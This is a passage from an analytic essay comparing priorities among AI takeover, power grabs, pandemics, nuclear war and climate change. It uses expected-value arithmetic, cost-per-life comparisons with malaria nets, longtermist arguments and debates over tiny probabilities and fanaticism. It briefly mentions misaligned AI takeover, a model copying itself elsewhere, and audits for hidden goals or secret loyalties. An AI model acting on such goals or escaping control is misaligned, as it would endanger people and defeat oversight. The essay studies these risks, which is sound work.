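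80,000 Hours' list and the survey of summit attendees therefore conflict less than they seem to. 80,000 Hours was judging where one more person could do the most good, while the attendees were judging how the existing split of effort should change. If two problems are almost tied and one has perhaps twenty times as many people working on it, a small disagreement about how effective newcomers would be can reverse the order. When 80,000 Hours added power grabs to its list in June 2025, it wrote in *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* that they might be even more important to work on than AI takeover, but also that they might add little danger if people dealt with the other problems on the list.

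A smaller poll at the summit asked 16 people where they would place one highly capable person who could work on anything. Concentration of human power came first and misaligned AI second. With so few answers, the order could easily have been different. The question was also about the value of extra work, not the likelihood of each catastrophe. Language models usually choose loss of control instead, but power grabs were not among their options.

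### How sure one can be of an order

Suppose someone's best guesses are 5% for misaligned takeover and 3% for a power grab. They are 90% sure that much better evidence would change each guess by no more than a factor of ten, leaving it between 0.5% and 50% for takeover and between 0.3% and 30% for a power grab. Suppose also that the errors are independent and that each figure has a lognormal distribution, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve.

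On a scale of powers of ten, a factor of ten is one unit. About 90% of a bell curve lies within 1.645 standard deviations of the middle, so each standard deviation is 1/1.645, or about 0.61 units. Writing Φ(z) for the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations,

P(takeover above 1%) = Φ(log₁₀ 5 / 0.61) ≈ 0.87

P(power grab above 1%) = Φ(log₁₀ 3 / 0.61) ≈ 0.78.

The chance that at least one is above 1% is then

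1 − 0.13 × 0.22 ≈ 0.97.

To find the chance that takeover is the larger, compare the gap between the two best guesses with the uncertainty about that gap. The standard deviation of the difference is √2 × 0.61, or about 0.86, so

P(takeover above power grab) = Φ(log₁₀(5/3) / 0.86) ≈ 0.60.

This person can be about 97% sure that at least one danger has a probability above 1%, but only about 60% sure which danger is greater. With this much uncertainty, they could be 90% sure that takeover is the greater danger only if their best guess for it were nearly 13 times their best guess for a power grab.

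Errors are unlikely to be independent. Someone who underestimates how quickly AI will improve may set both figures too low, which would make the errors positively correlated. A misjudgement about alignment could have the opposite effect. If alignment is easier than they think, takeover is less likely, but a power grab may be more likely because the plotters' AI will do as it is told. The correlation changes both results:

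| Correlation between the errors | At least one above 1% | Takeover above power grab |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 99.6% | 58% |
| 0 | 97% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 64% |
| 0.9 | 89% | 79% |
| 1 | 87% | 100% |

Shared errors make the order more certain because they move both figures in the same direction, but even at a correlation of 0.9, the order has about a one-in-five chance of being wrong. Shared errors also make it more likely that both figures are far too high, so this person becomes less sure that at least one of the dangers exceeds 1%.

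The amount of uncertainty can change the order. Suppose the 5% for takeover is uncertain only by a factor of three, while the 3% for a power grab is still uncertain by a factor of ten. The average is then about 6% for takeover and about 7.5% for a power grab (counting anything above 100% as 100%). Decisions depend on these averages, so the pathway with the lower best guess could deserve the higher rank.

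### Spreading effort and helping on several pathways

The first people to work on a problem usually take the best opportunities, so later recruits may achieve more elsewhere. This is a stronger reason to divide effort equally than uncertainty about the order, which is not enough by itself. 80,000 Hours adds that people who explore a neglected problem can find out whether others should join them. Clarke and colleagues made a similar case for studying less familiar scenarios, because researchers had examined the scenario of a single hostile AI far more closely than others they considered about as likely.

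One reader inferred from their survey that work on cooperation might be only about half as important as work on the hardest kind of alignment. Clarke doubted that the answers could justify that comparison, because the scenarios overlapped and better cooperation could make both war and misaligned AI less likely. He thought people should compare specific plans instead.

Plans that help on several pathways are attractive when the ranking of pathways is uncertain. Suppose the probabilities are 5% for takeover and 3% for a power grab, with no overlap. A safeguard that cuts both by a tenth lowers the total by 0.8 percentage points. A safeguard against takeover alone would have to cut that probability by more than 16% to do better, or by more than about 27% if the two probabilities were swapped.

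Hadshar recommends alignment audits and stronger information security inside AI companies to stop people from training AI to serve their private interests. An audit that can find a secret loyalty might also find a goal that nobody intended. Good security could keep a model away from terrorists and plotters, and make it harder for the model to copy itself elsewhere. Saeri and colleagues likewise argue that safeguards on the model itself could reduce several risks at once, since one model could help with cyberattacks, propaganda and weapons. But such safeguards would do much less against gradual disempowerment, which could happen even if every AI system did what its user asked.

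Some measures that reduce one danger increase another. The July 2026 essay *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, by a researcher at OpenAI and Harvard, contrasts restricting access to powerful AI with distributing it widely. Restrictions may keep dangerous models away from terrorists, but they also concentrate power among the people who still have access. The writer therefore prefers narrow restrictions aimed at specific, measurable dangers. He also expects that if AI turns out badly, many causes will probably have contributed, which would make a strict ranking of pathways less useful.

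Suppose a policy of central control would cut takeover by a fifth but make a power grab a fifth more likely. With takeover at 5% and a power grab at 3%, it lowers the total by 0.4 percentage points. With the two reversed, it raises the total by 0.4 points. If there is a 60% chance that the first order is right, the expected benefit is only

0.60 × 0.4 − 0.40 × 0.4 = 0.08

percentage points, a tenth of what the safeguard that helps with both would achieve.

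The same problem arises within a single pathway. In *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*, Hadshar notes that some people mainly fear the head of an AI company, others fear a head of state, and others think economic forces could concentrate power even if nobody sought it. Tighter government control of AI companies might protect against an ambitious chief executive but make it easier for an ambitious president to concentrate power.

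### When it is worth paying to settle the order

Suppose a foundation has $100 million, enough to cut the probability of one pathway by a tenth. It thinks there is a 60% chance that takeover is at 6% and a power grab at 2%, and a 40% chance that these are reversed. If it backs work on takeover now, the expected reduction in risk is

0.60 × 0.6 + 0.40 × 0.2 = 0.44

percentage points. If it knew the true order, it could always achieve 0.6. Assuming that the reduction is proportional to the money spent, the foundation could pay up to about $27 million to find out. If the two figures were 4.2% and 3.8% instead, finding out would be worth less than $4 million, because choosing wrongly would cost so little.

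Real studies are unlikely to answer the question with certainty. A study that identified the greater danger 70% of the time would be worth about $8 million in the first case. A study that was right 60% of the time would be worth nothing, because the foundation already has a 60% chance of being right if it backs work on takeover.

A study that is right even 70% of the time may be hard to design, since one of the best questions from the 2023 adversarial collaboration was unlikely to narrow the disagreement between the two sides by much. Experiments on whether audits can find hidden goals may be a better use of the money than another survey, because they could improve a safeguard even if they didn't settle the ranking.

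The ranking matters most when measures against different pathways conflict, as with central control. A foundation that would fund better information security whichever pathway came first doesn't need to know the ranking.

### The case for concentrating on one pathway

A single donor rarely gives enough to use up the good projects on one pathway, though a whole field can. If $1,000 does more good when spent on preventing AI takeover than on preventing power grabs, the next $1,000 probably does too, and splitting the money would lower the expected benefit. This is true even if the donor is only 60% sure that takeover ranks above power grabs, as long as work on takeover has the higher expected benefit.

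Some projects also need a minimum amount of effort before they achieve anything. If a secure data centre costs $80 million and a working system for auditing models costs another $80 million, a foundation that gives $50 million to each may get neither. Similarly, someone who changes field every two years may never learn enough to be useful. For an individual, skills and opportunities can matter more than the ranking. 80,000 Hours advises taking an excellent opportunity on a lower-ranked problem over a mediocre one on the top problem.

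People who think takeover is likely have a stronger reason to concentrate on it. Raising its probability from 5% to 50% in the earlier table increases the expected loss per person working on it tenfold, to 0.045%. That more than cancels the eightfold advantage of working on power grabs. Preventing a power grab would also achieve less, because the two are competing risks.

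## From probabilities to priorities across causes

Donors and governments can only decide what to do with the next unit of money or work, so a risk's priority depends on how much that unit would reduce the risk, multiplied by what is at stake. Even an enormous risk can be a low priority if nobody knows how to reduce it, or if other people already fund all the promising work.

### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

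People who compare causes often split this question into three. Scale is how much good it would do to solve the whole problem. Tractability is how much of the problem a given percentage increase in effort would solve. Neglectedness is how little effort the problem gets already, and it matters because an extra dollar is a bigger percentage increase for a small field than for a large one. Multiplying the three gives the good done by an extra dollar:

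(good done / share of problem solved) × (share solved / percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase / extra dollar).

80,000 Hours estimates that about $1 billion a year is spent on AI alignment and control, $10 billion on catastrophic pandemics and $100 billion on climate change. An extra $100 million would therefore increase AI spending by 10%, pandemic spending by 1% and climate spending by 0.1%. If the problems were equally large and tractable, the money would do a hundred times as much good in AI as in climate change.

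Tractability is the hardest of the three to estimate for AI because researchers can't observe whether a safety project prevented an AI takeover. For malaria, they can compare deaths in places with and without bed nets.

### Counting only people now alive

If spending $1 billion on AI safety cut the chance of human extinction by one in 100,000, it would save 80,000 lives in expectation, at $12,500 each. If the cut were a tenth as large, the same money would save 8,000 lives at $125,000 each.

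The best global health charities do better than either figure. GiveWell, which looks for the most cost-effective ways to save and improve lives, recently granted $276 million for malaria nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. It expects the grant to avert about 67,000 deaths, or one for every $4,100. Giving What We Can's *Finishing the fight* gives an average of $5,000 per death averted for malaria charities. At $4,100 per death averted, nets save about three times as many lives per dollar as the AI work in the first case and about thirty times as many in the second. To match the nets, $1 billion spent on AI work would have to cut the chance of extinction by about one in 33,000. GiveWell expects to grant more than $1 billion in 2026, so the comparison is realistic at this scale.

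Counting years of life instead of lives would favour nets even more, because most people who die of malaria are young children. But AI safety work might also prevent disasters that kill many people but not everyone, and the figure of 80,000 doesn't include those.

The one in 100,000 comes from two philosophers. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, assumed at least a 0.1% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe as bad as extinction in the coming century. They also assumed that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent it in at least 1% of the cases where it would otherwise happen. Keeping their 1% and changing the probability gives very different costs:

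| Chance that AI kills everyone | Expected lives saved by $1 billion | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (Hubinger's threshold) | 8 million | $125 |
| 3% (median AI expert in the 2022 tournament) | 2.4 million | about $420 |
| 0.38% (median superforecaster in the same tournament) | 304,000 | about $3,300 |
| 0.1% (Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figure) | 80,000 | $12,500 |
| 0.00002% (Thorstad's 2021 estimate, if every catastrophe meant extinction) | 16 | $62.5 million |

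AI safety work is about as good as bed nets on the superforecasters' figure and about ten times better on the AI experts' figure, even if we give no weight to future generations.

All five rows assume that an extra $1 billion would prevent 1% of catastrophes, but Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that there is no hard quantitative evidence for the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work. They chose the figure when the only major foundation focused on the problem was spending less than $30 million a year on it. An extra $1 billion would have transformed the field then, but would only double a year's spending now. If it prevented 0.1% of catastrophes instead, every cost in the table would be ten times higher, and nets would be about eight times as cost-effective as AI work on the superforecasters' figure.

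The mathematician Timothy Gowers repeats the basic reasoning in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (October 2026). Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, was leaving mathematical research for AI safety and had asked Gowers to advise his new Mathematical AI Safety Institute. Gowers explains Tsimerman's view that the problem needs as many people as possible working on it. If mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is more than eight million, so the work is surely worth doing. Gowers had until recently worried more about climate change, and he joined the advisory panel because he didn't know how worried about AI he ought to be.

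Gowers's figure of eight million lives saved in expectation requires cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points, such as from 10% to 9.9%. Cutting a 10% risk by 0.1% of itself would save 800,000 lives in expectation. Either number would justify a few mathematicians' careers, but Gowers gives no argument that mathematicians could achieve either reduction. Tsimerman himself thinks a treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more for safety, especially in the short term.

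### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Governments already spend far more than $12,500 to save a life. American agencies estimate how much people will pay to reduce their own risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $7 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $7 million.

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply this method to global catastrophes, which they define as events that kill at least five billion people. They describe a ten-year programme against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that would cost the United States less than $400 billion. They think it would lower the chance of a global catastrophe during the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since such a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of a world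 population of up to nine billion, the programme would save

0.001 × 5/9 × 330 million ≈ 180,000

At $7 million each, the American lives saved in expectation are worth about $1.27 trillion. If the whole benefit is assumed to arrive after ten years and is discounted at 7% a year, it falls to $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80% of the benefit would go to Americans already alive. With the best guess of a 0.5-point reduction, the benefits are more than five times the cost.

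This is a good argument for a government programme, but it is mostly about pandemics. Of the roughly $320 billion that Shulman and Thornley itemise, about $300 billion is for measures such as vaccines, protective equipment and a network to monitor waste water for new pathogens. Up to $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. On the same assumptions, that $10 billion would pay for itself if it cut the chance of a global catastrophe by about one in 65,000.

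The case for the pandemic spending also involves the least speculation. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year. Shulman and Thornley can base that calculation on how often such pandemics have happened, whereas for AI they have to rely on estimates like Carlsmith's.

Passing a government's cost-benefit test is also much easier than saving lives more cheaply than bed nets do. If we count deaths in every country, reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points saves an expected five million lives for $400 billion, or $80,000 each. That is far less than the $7 million at which an agency might value a life, but about twenty times the cost of saving one with nets. A finance minister and a charitable donor could therefore choose differently even if they agreed on every probability.

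### AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change

Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* gives the best-known comparison of existential risks. In a talk four years later, Ord, in *The Precipice Revisited*, repeated his estimates for the next hundred years and described how each risk had changed:

| Source of risk | Chance of existential catastrophe | Direction of change by 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | Mixed |
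| Pandemics | 1 in 30 | Mixed |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | Up |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | Down |

The low figure for nuclear war reflects how hard it would be for a war to permanently end humanity's prospects. Ord put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at about 5%, so he thought only about one such war in fifty would be an existential catastrophe. He became more worried after Russia invaded Ukraine and the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals neared its expiry in February 2026. The MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, also stopped funding the field. The increases in risk and neglect both made an extra dollar for this work more valuable.

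Climate risk fell partly because emissions were heading for the lower part of the range scientists had considered. Scientists had also narrowed their estimate of how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide causes. The likely range had been 1.5°C to 4.5°C for forty years and is now 2.5°C to 4°C, which makes the most extreme outcomes less probable. Ord's figure covers only existential catastrophe, so it is a poor guide to how much governments should spend to prevent floods and famines.

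Ord was encouraged that several COVID-19 vaccines were ready within a year, when the previous record was ten years. But governments spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic, and researchers kept making pathogens more dangerous to study them.

Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 for AI combined a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 with a 20% chance of existential catastrophe if it arrived. Most forecasters now expect human-level AI much sooner, and raising the 50% to 100% would double his estimate to 1 in 5. In 2024 he was somewhat reassured that language models were not inherently agents and had been trained on a great deal of text about human values. Companies have since built agents out of them, so the first reason is now much weaker.

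Ord's estimates, combined with the spending figures, show how much neglectedness can matter. He thinks AI is three times as dangerous as pandemics, and AI safety gets about a tenth as much money. If the same percentage increase in spending cut each risk by the same proportion, an extra dollar spent on AI safety would reduce existential risk 30 times as much as one spent on pandemics, and 10,000 times as much as one spent on climate change.

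The figure of thirty is much less certain than it looks. 80,000 Hours considers pandemics unusually solvable, since better air filters and stockpiles of masks would help against almost any airborne disease, while researchers disagree about whether anyone can align superintelligence. Ord also warned in the book that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. If his estimate for AI is three times too high and his estimate for pandemics three times too low, pandemics are the greater danger, at 1 in 10 compared with 1 in 30 for AI. The two categories also overlap, since a pathogen designed with AI could count under either, and the 2026 expert panel disagreed about which catastrophes to attribute to AI.

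### The longtermist case

Longtermists think improving the far future should be a key moral priority, because nearly everyone who will ever live may not have been born yet. In an existential catastrophe, humanity would lose that whole future as well as the people alive at the time.

Greaves and MacAskill put the expected number of future beings at no less than 10²⁴, counting the chance that people settle other planets or create conscious digital minds. They also test two lower figures. The lowest, 10¹⁴, assumes that ten billion people live on Earth in each century for a million years and that nobody ever leaves. They then estimate how many lives $100 would save, or add to the future, in expectation:

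| Use of $100 | 10²⁴ future beings | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Pandemic prevention | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Detecting asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Bed nets (near-term effects only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

Under the two larger estimates of the future's size, all three ways of reducing risk save more lives per dollar than bed nets. Under the smallest, only AI work does, by a factor of 4,000. If only people now alive are counted, $100 of AI work would save 0.008 lives, about a third as many as $100 spent on nets. On these numbers, AI work therefore beats nets only if future generations are counted, and the cautious version of the longtermist case depends on the AI estimate, which has the least evidence behind it.

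The argument also assumes that it is a great loss if future people never exist, a moral premise many people reject. Shulman and Thornley object that the argument would justify more than a democracy could accept. If extinction would prevent 10²⁴ future lives, almost any sacrifice by the present generation is worth making to reduce its probability slightly. Governments might have to cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies whose residents never leave. Shulman and Thornley think longtermists should ask governments for ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead, because voters would accept it and it would reduce existential risk by almost as much. Longtermists could then try to persuade people to pay voluntarily for things that mainly help future generations, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild.

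### Thorstad on the value of surviving this century

Thorstad accepts longtermists' moral premises but disputes their expected-value calculations. In *High risk, low reward*, he argues that people who think existential risk is high should usually expect less value from reducing it, because if humanity survives this century, it may well perish in the next.

His simplest model gives every century the same value, *v*, and the same risk of extinction, *r*. Humanity enjoys a century's value only if it survives that century, so the expected value of the future is

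V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + ... = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries like this one. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, and later centuries stay as dangerous as before. The chance of surviving this century rises by *f* × *r*. Surviving is worth this century plus everything expected afterwards, which is v + V, or v/r. The gain is therefore

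f × r × v/r = f × v.

The *r* cancels out, so halving the risk is worth half a century whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. When the risk is higher, there is more of it to remove, but the future being saved is shorter.

We can use the same model to estimate the cost per life saved by the original $1 billion. Cutting this century's risk by one in 100,000 gains v/r divided by 100,000. With ten billion lives in each century, a constant risk of 20% makes that gain 500,000 lives, at $2,000 each. A constant risk of 0.1% makes it 100 million lives, at $10 each. A longtermist who expects every century to be very dangerous should therefore think the AI work is about twice as good as bed nets, not thousands of times better.

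Thorstad tests several assumptions that might still give reducing existential risk a very high value. If the value of each century grows linearly, so that the tenth is worth ten times as much as the first, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is worth only half as much as the present century. If value grows with the square of time, the same cut is worth 4.5 times as much as the present century. Even lowering the risk by a tenth in every future century would gain only five-ninths of a century's value.

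What does work is to assume that the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 20% per century for a while and then drops permanently. Thorstad gives the value of a 10% cut in this century's risk, measured in centuries like the present one:

| Risk per century after the dangerous period | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
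| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The period of danger has to be short and the later risk very low. Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend, the person should spend heavily on staying alive, but if it lasts a year, they will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

Thorstad finds the usual reasons for expecting safety unconvincing. Ord hopes that humanity will grow wiser, more patient and more united. But if a country with 5% of the world's people united with all the others, it would have only twenty times as many citizens to protect, which Thorstad considers far from enough. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that richer societies will spend more on safety, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. Thorstad replies that the main dangers come from new technology, and that using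 technology for protection also creates new risks. For example, a device that can deflect an asteroid away from Earth can also deflect one towards it.

These are fair doubts about dangers in general, but Thorstad explicitly sets aside the most important argument here, that AI itself could end the dangerous period. Humanity may face the risk of takeover mainly once, when superintelligence first appears, and well-aligned systems might then help prevent pandemics and wars. If the danger lasted one century and the later risk were 0.1%, a 10% cut would be worth 20 centuries.

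One proposed route to lasting safety is a single AI-backed authority that can suppress every new threat, but such an authority would be very hard to distinguish from a successful power grab. If power stays divided, the risk of war and misuse may never fall to 0.1%. Thorstad's argument is therefore a good reason to distrust the very large numbers until someone explains what would keep the later centuries safe. It does not weaken the case based on people now alive, because their deaths would be just as bad however short humanity's future is.

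### How organisations choose

80,000 Hours ranks loss of control of AI, concentration of power and engineered pandemics above war between great powers, factory farming, global health and climate change. It estimates that work on AI risks could plausibly do 100 times as much good as work on the best global health programmes. Counting only people alive today, that would mean saving lives for about $41 each, a hundredth of what it costs with bed nets, and $1 billion would have to cut the chance of extinction by 0.3 percentage points. Someone who doubts that money can achieve this has to count the benefits to future generations to reach the hundredfold figure. The ranking is still useful to a person who shares 80,000 Hours' values.

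Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, has built a model that compares projects in global health, animal welfare and existential risk by the healthy life gained per dollar. As in Froolow's essay, the model samples many possible values for its uncertain inputs. Users can also allow for the chance that a project does nothing or makes things worse, which matters a great deal for AI.

Suppose a $1 billion project has a 90% chance of doing nothing, a 7% chance of cutting extinction risk by one in 1,000, and a 3% chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected cut is

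(0.07 − 0.03) / 1,000 = 1 in 25,000,

which saves 320,000 lives at about $3,100 each and narrowly beats nets. If the chances of helping and harming are 6% and 4%, the cost doubles to about $6,300 and nets win. At 5% each, the project is worthless. Few people could say with confidence which of these describes a new AI policy, so a common scale makes the crucial assumptions visible without making them much easier to settle.

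Some funders divide their money between worldviews instead of putting all of it where one calculation gives the highest number. A worldview is a set of moral and factual assumptions, such as that people now alive matter most, or that future generations count equally and humanity can protect them. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has long supported both work on AI risk and global health. In August 2026, it announced its largest grant ever, which provided $212 million of the $276 million for a bed net programme in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (Coefficient Giving, 2026).

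Without such a division, the worldview with the highest estimates tends to get the whole budget. Suppose a donor gives a 1% credence to the estimate that $100 of AI work saves 100 lives, and otherwise expects it to save none. On average, $100 would then save one life, which is still forty times what nets achieve. The donor would give everything to AI based on an estimate they think is 99% likely to be wrong. Giving each worldview its own budget prevents this. With a $100 million fund, the donor could spend $70 million on nets, saving about 17,000 people, and $30 million on AI safety.

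Dividing the money between worldviews means that much of it will look badly spent from any one of them. If the longtermist estimate is right, the $70 million did a tiny fraction of the good it could have done. The shares are also somewhat arbitrary, since a 70% credence in a worldview does not by itself justify giving it 70% of the money. Within a worldview, funders can move money until the last dollar does equal good everywhere, and Coefficient Giving expects its 2026 funding to bring GiveWell's programmes roughly into line with its own standard for grants. No similar test exists for comparing saving a child from malaria with slightly improving the prospects of people a million years from now.

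Fixed shares can also waste opportunities that won't last. If the most dangerous years for AI come before 2030, the AI budget should be spent early, whereas families will probably still need bed nets in 2035. The managers of the global health budget could lend money to the AI budget now in return for a larger share later. They should do so only if the repayment would save more children than would die because of the delay.

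## Whether very small probabilities should guide action

Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% could still think that a $1 million donation to AI safety has only a one-in-100-million chance of preventing it. Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figures imply about that rate. With eight billion people alive, the donation would save 80 lives on average, but it would almost certainly save nobody.

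People often confuse the probability of a catastrophe with the probability that one person's action will prevent it. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, describe a donor called Evie whose $1,000 has perhaps a one-in-a-trillion-trillion chance of preventing human extinction. They point out that extinction itself could be far more likely than that. An objection to acting on tiny probabilities therefore applies to her donation even if the risk of extinction is high.

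### Pascal's mugging

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal’s mugging*, imagines a mugger who has forgotten his gun and tries to talk the mathematician Blaise Pascal out of his wallet. He claims to have magical powers and promises a reward tomorrow. Pascal puts the chance that he will deliver at one in 10 quadrillion. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. On average that is worth

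10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶ = 100

happy days for the price of one, and Pascal, who always maximises expected value, hands over the wallet. A lower probability would not have saved him, because the mugger could have promised more. Yudkowsky had named the problem two years earlier.

Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* rewrites the mugging story around existential risk. A stranger in a pub tells Pascal's descendant that a secret group is preparing a deadly plague, and that the brewery needs the price of one more pint to finish a vaccine. The descendant gives the story a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of being true. But humanity's future might contain ten quadrillion lives, so buying the pint saves ten lives in expectation. The stranger adds that every choice, even which shop to drive to, has some tiny effect on the chance of extinction, and that nothing guarantees these effects cancel out exactly. That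 is true but hard to act on, because a driver who can't tell which shop is the safer choice for humanity has no reason to prefer either.

Some critics think work on AI risk has the same structure as Pascal's mugging, with a tiny chance of success multiplied by an enormous future. The usual reply is that the danger itself is not tiny. Carlsmith's 5% comes from an argument that people can check step by step, whereas the mugger offers only his word. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* compares such work to voting. If one vote has a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding an election, and the better candidate would make 300 million people $100 better off each, the vote is worth $3,000 to the public on average, and few people would consider casting it a case of Pascal's mugging.

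The reply doesn't show that any particular project works, and it doesn't help someone who accepts Thorstad's 2021 estimate of one in five million. If $1 million removes the same share of that smaller risk as it would of a 5% risk, it has a one-in-25-trillion chance of preventing extinction and saves about 0.0003 lives in expectation. To reach 80 expected lives, this person would have to count about two quadrillion future beings, which would make their reasoning much more like the mugger's.

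### Reckless, timid or intransitive

Refusing to pay the mugger is easy. Finding a general rule that permits the refusal is much harder, as Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, demonstrate. They imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but works only 99.9% of the time. That seems a good trade, so the devil offers another on the same terms. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and its probability by 0.999:

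| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | about 50% |
| 18,412 | 10¹⁸⁴¹² | about one in 100 million |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than one in 10²¹ |

Every trade looks like an improvement, but someone who accepts them all gives up a guaranteed year of life and almost certainly dies that night.

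The specific numbers don't matter. If a large enough increase in a good's size can always make up for a slight drop in its probability, then a series of improvements can lead from a certain good to a much larger one whose probability is as close to zero as one likes. If betterness is transitive (if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C), the final gamble must be better than the original certainty. Beckstead and Thomas call a theory with this result reckless. A timid theory avoids it by permitting someone, at some point, to refuse a slight drop in probability however much the prize grows. A theory that is neither reckless nor timid must reject transitivity.

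Timidity is harder to accept than it sounds. A timid theory might hold that a 9.9% chance of saving any number of people, however large, is no better than a 10% chance of saving 1,000. But if the 10% gamble is changed to save 10,000 people 9.9% of the time and 999 people the other 0.1%, it seems clearly better. It can be changed again to save 100,000 people or 998, and so on until the smaller number reaches zero. After 1,000 improvements, the gamble is a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people, which under the timid theory is no better than the original.

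The most natural timid theory puts a ceiling on value, so that extra lives count for less and less as the total approaches it. But the total includes lives in distant galaxies and the distant past. If those lives had gone well enough to bring the total near the ceiling, rescuing hundreds of millions of people from poverty here would matter very little. A reckless theory has a different problem, because it ranks even the slightest chance of an infinite reward above any finite good, even a certain one.

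### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

Fanaticism is almost the same view as recklessness. In *In defence of fanaticism*, Wilkinson considers a donor with $2,000 who can give to one of two charities. One would certainly save someone from malaria. The other studies whether an exotic form of matter could support blissful minds for ever, and the donation has perhaps a one-in-10¹⁰⁰ chance of bringing such minds into existence. A fanatic would fund the research. Wilkinson finds this counterintuitive, but he thinks every alternative is worse, and he distrusts people's instincts about small probabilities. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict when the fingerprint evidence had a one-in-100 chance of being a false match as when the chance was one in a million.

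One of his arguments concerns scale. Suppose someone would rather save 1,000 people for certain than take a one-in-a-million chance of saving any number, however large. Suppose they would still give up saving one person for certain for a one-in-a-million chance of saving some vast number. If the number of lives in both options of the second choice is multiplied by 1,000, they now prefer the certain option, although the probabilities and the ratio of lives between the options are unchanged.

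People who refuse a one-in-a-million chance of an enormous prize could be consistent by refusing it even when the certain alternative is trivial. But then there must be two almost identical probabilities, somewhere between one in a million and certainty, where no prize at the lower probability, however large, is better than a trivial prize at the higher one. Wilkinson finds such sensitivity to a tiny difference in probability absurd. He adds that a ceiling on value would make a donor's best choice today depend on how well life went in ancient Egypt.

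These arguments make a good case that avoiding fanaticism has drawbacks. Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (2023) goes further, arguing that the intuitions against fanaticism are untenable in their full generality. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* replies that common sense requires something less extreme. Wilkinson's examples assume the probabilities are known, but nobody can reliably estimate a chance of one in 10¹⁰⁰, because the chance of a mistake in the reasoning is much larger. A person could therefore accept fanaticism in principle and still have no idea which very unlikely outcome to pursue.

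### Ignoring probabilities below a threshold

Another way to refuse the mugger is to treat very small probabilities as zero. *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, an interview with the philosopher Petra Kosonen, gives three proposed cut-offs. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon chose one in 10,000 because that was a 56-year-old man's chance of dying on a given day, a risk sensible people ignore. His contemporary Condorcet chose one in 144,768 for a similar reason. The philosopher Bradley Monton suggests one in two quadrillion, though he thinks reasonable people may differ.

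If $1 billion buys a one-in-100,000 reduction in the chance of extinction, and smaller and larger sums work in proportion, these cut-offs have wildly different implications for donors:

| Cut-off | Probability | Smallest donation that reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon | one in 10,000 | $10 billion |
| Condorcet | one in 144,768 | about $690 million |
| Monton | one in two quadrillion | 5 cents |

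Buffon's rule would tell almost every donor to ignore AI risk, and Monton's would exclude nobody who gave more than small change.

Monton favours a cut-off because people live only once. Maximising expected value works well over a long series of gambles, but nobody lives long enough for one-in-a-quadrillion chances to average out. Wilkinson grants that this argument has some force when people choose for themselves. It has less force when they try to improve the world, because the world's fortunes depend on the choices of a great many people.

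Nicholas Smith, another philosopher, argues that nobody can calculate probabilities with perfect precision. Since people may ignore outcomes with a probability of exactly zero, he thinks a workable rule should also let them ignore outcomes with a probability very close to zero. Wilkinson replies that the same tolerance would then apply to the new cut-off, and to each one after that, until people could ignore everything. Smith's preferred version also lets the cut-off shrink to fit each decision, so it doesn't rule out fanaticism.

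Any fixed cut-off must also specify what it applies to. Kosonen points out that the chance of a pandemic ending humanity between one and two o'clock on a particular afternoon in 2055 is tiny, as is the chance for every other hour. Someone who applied the cut-off to each hour separately could ignore the danger over the whole century, however large it was.

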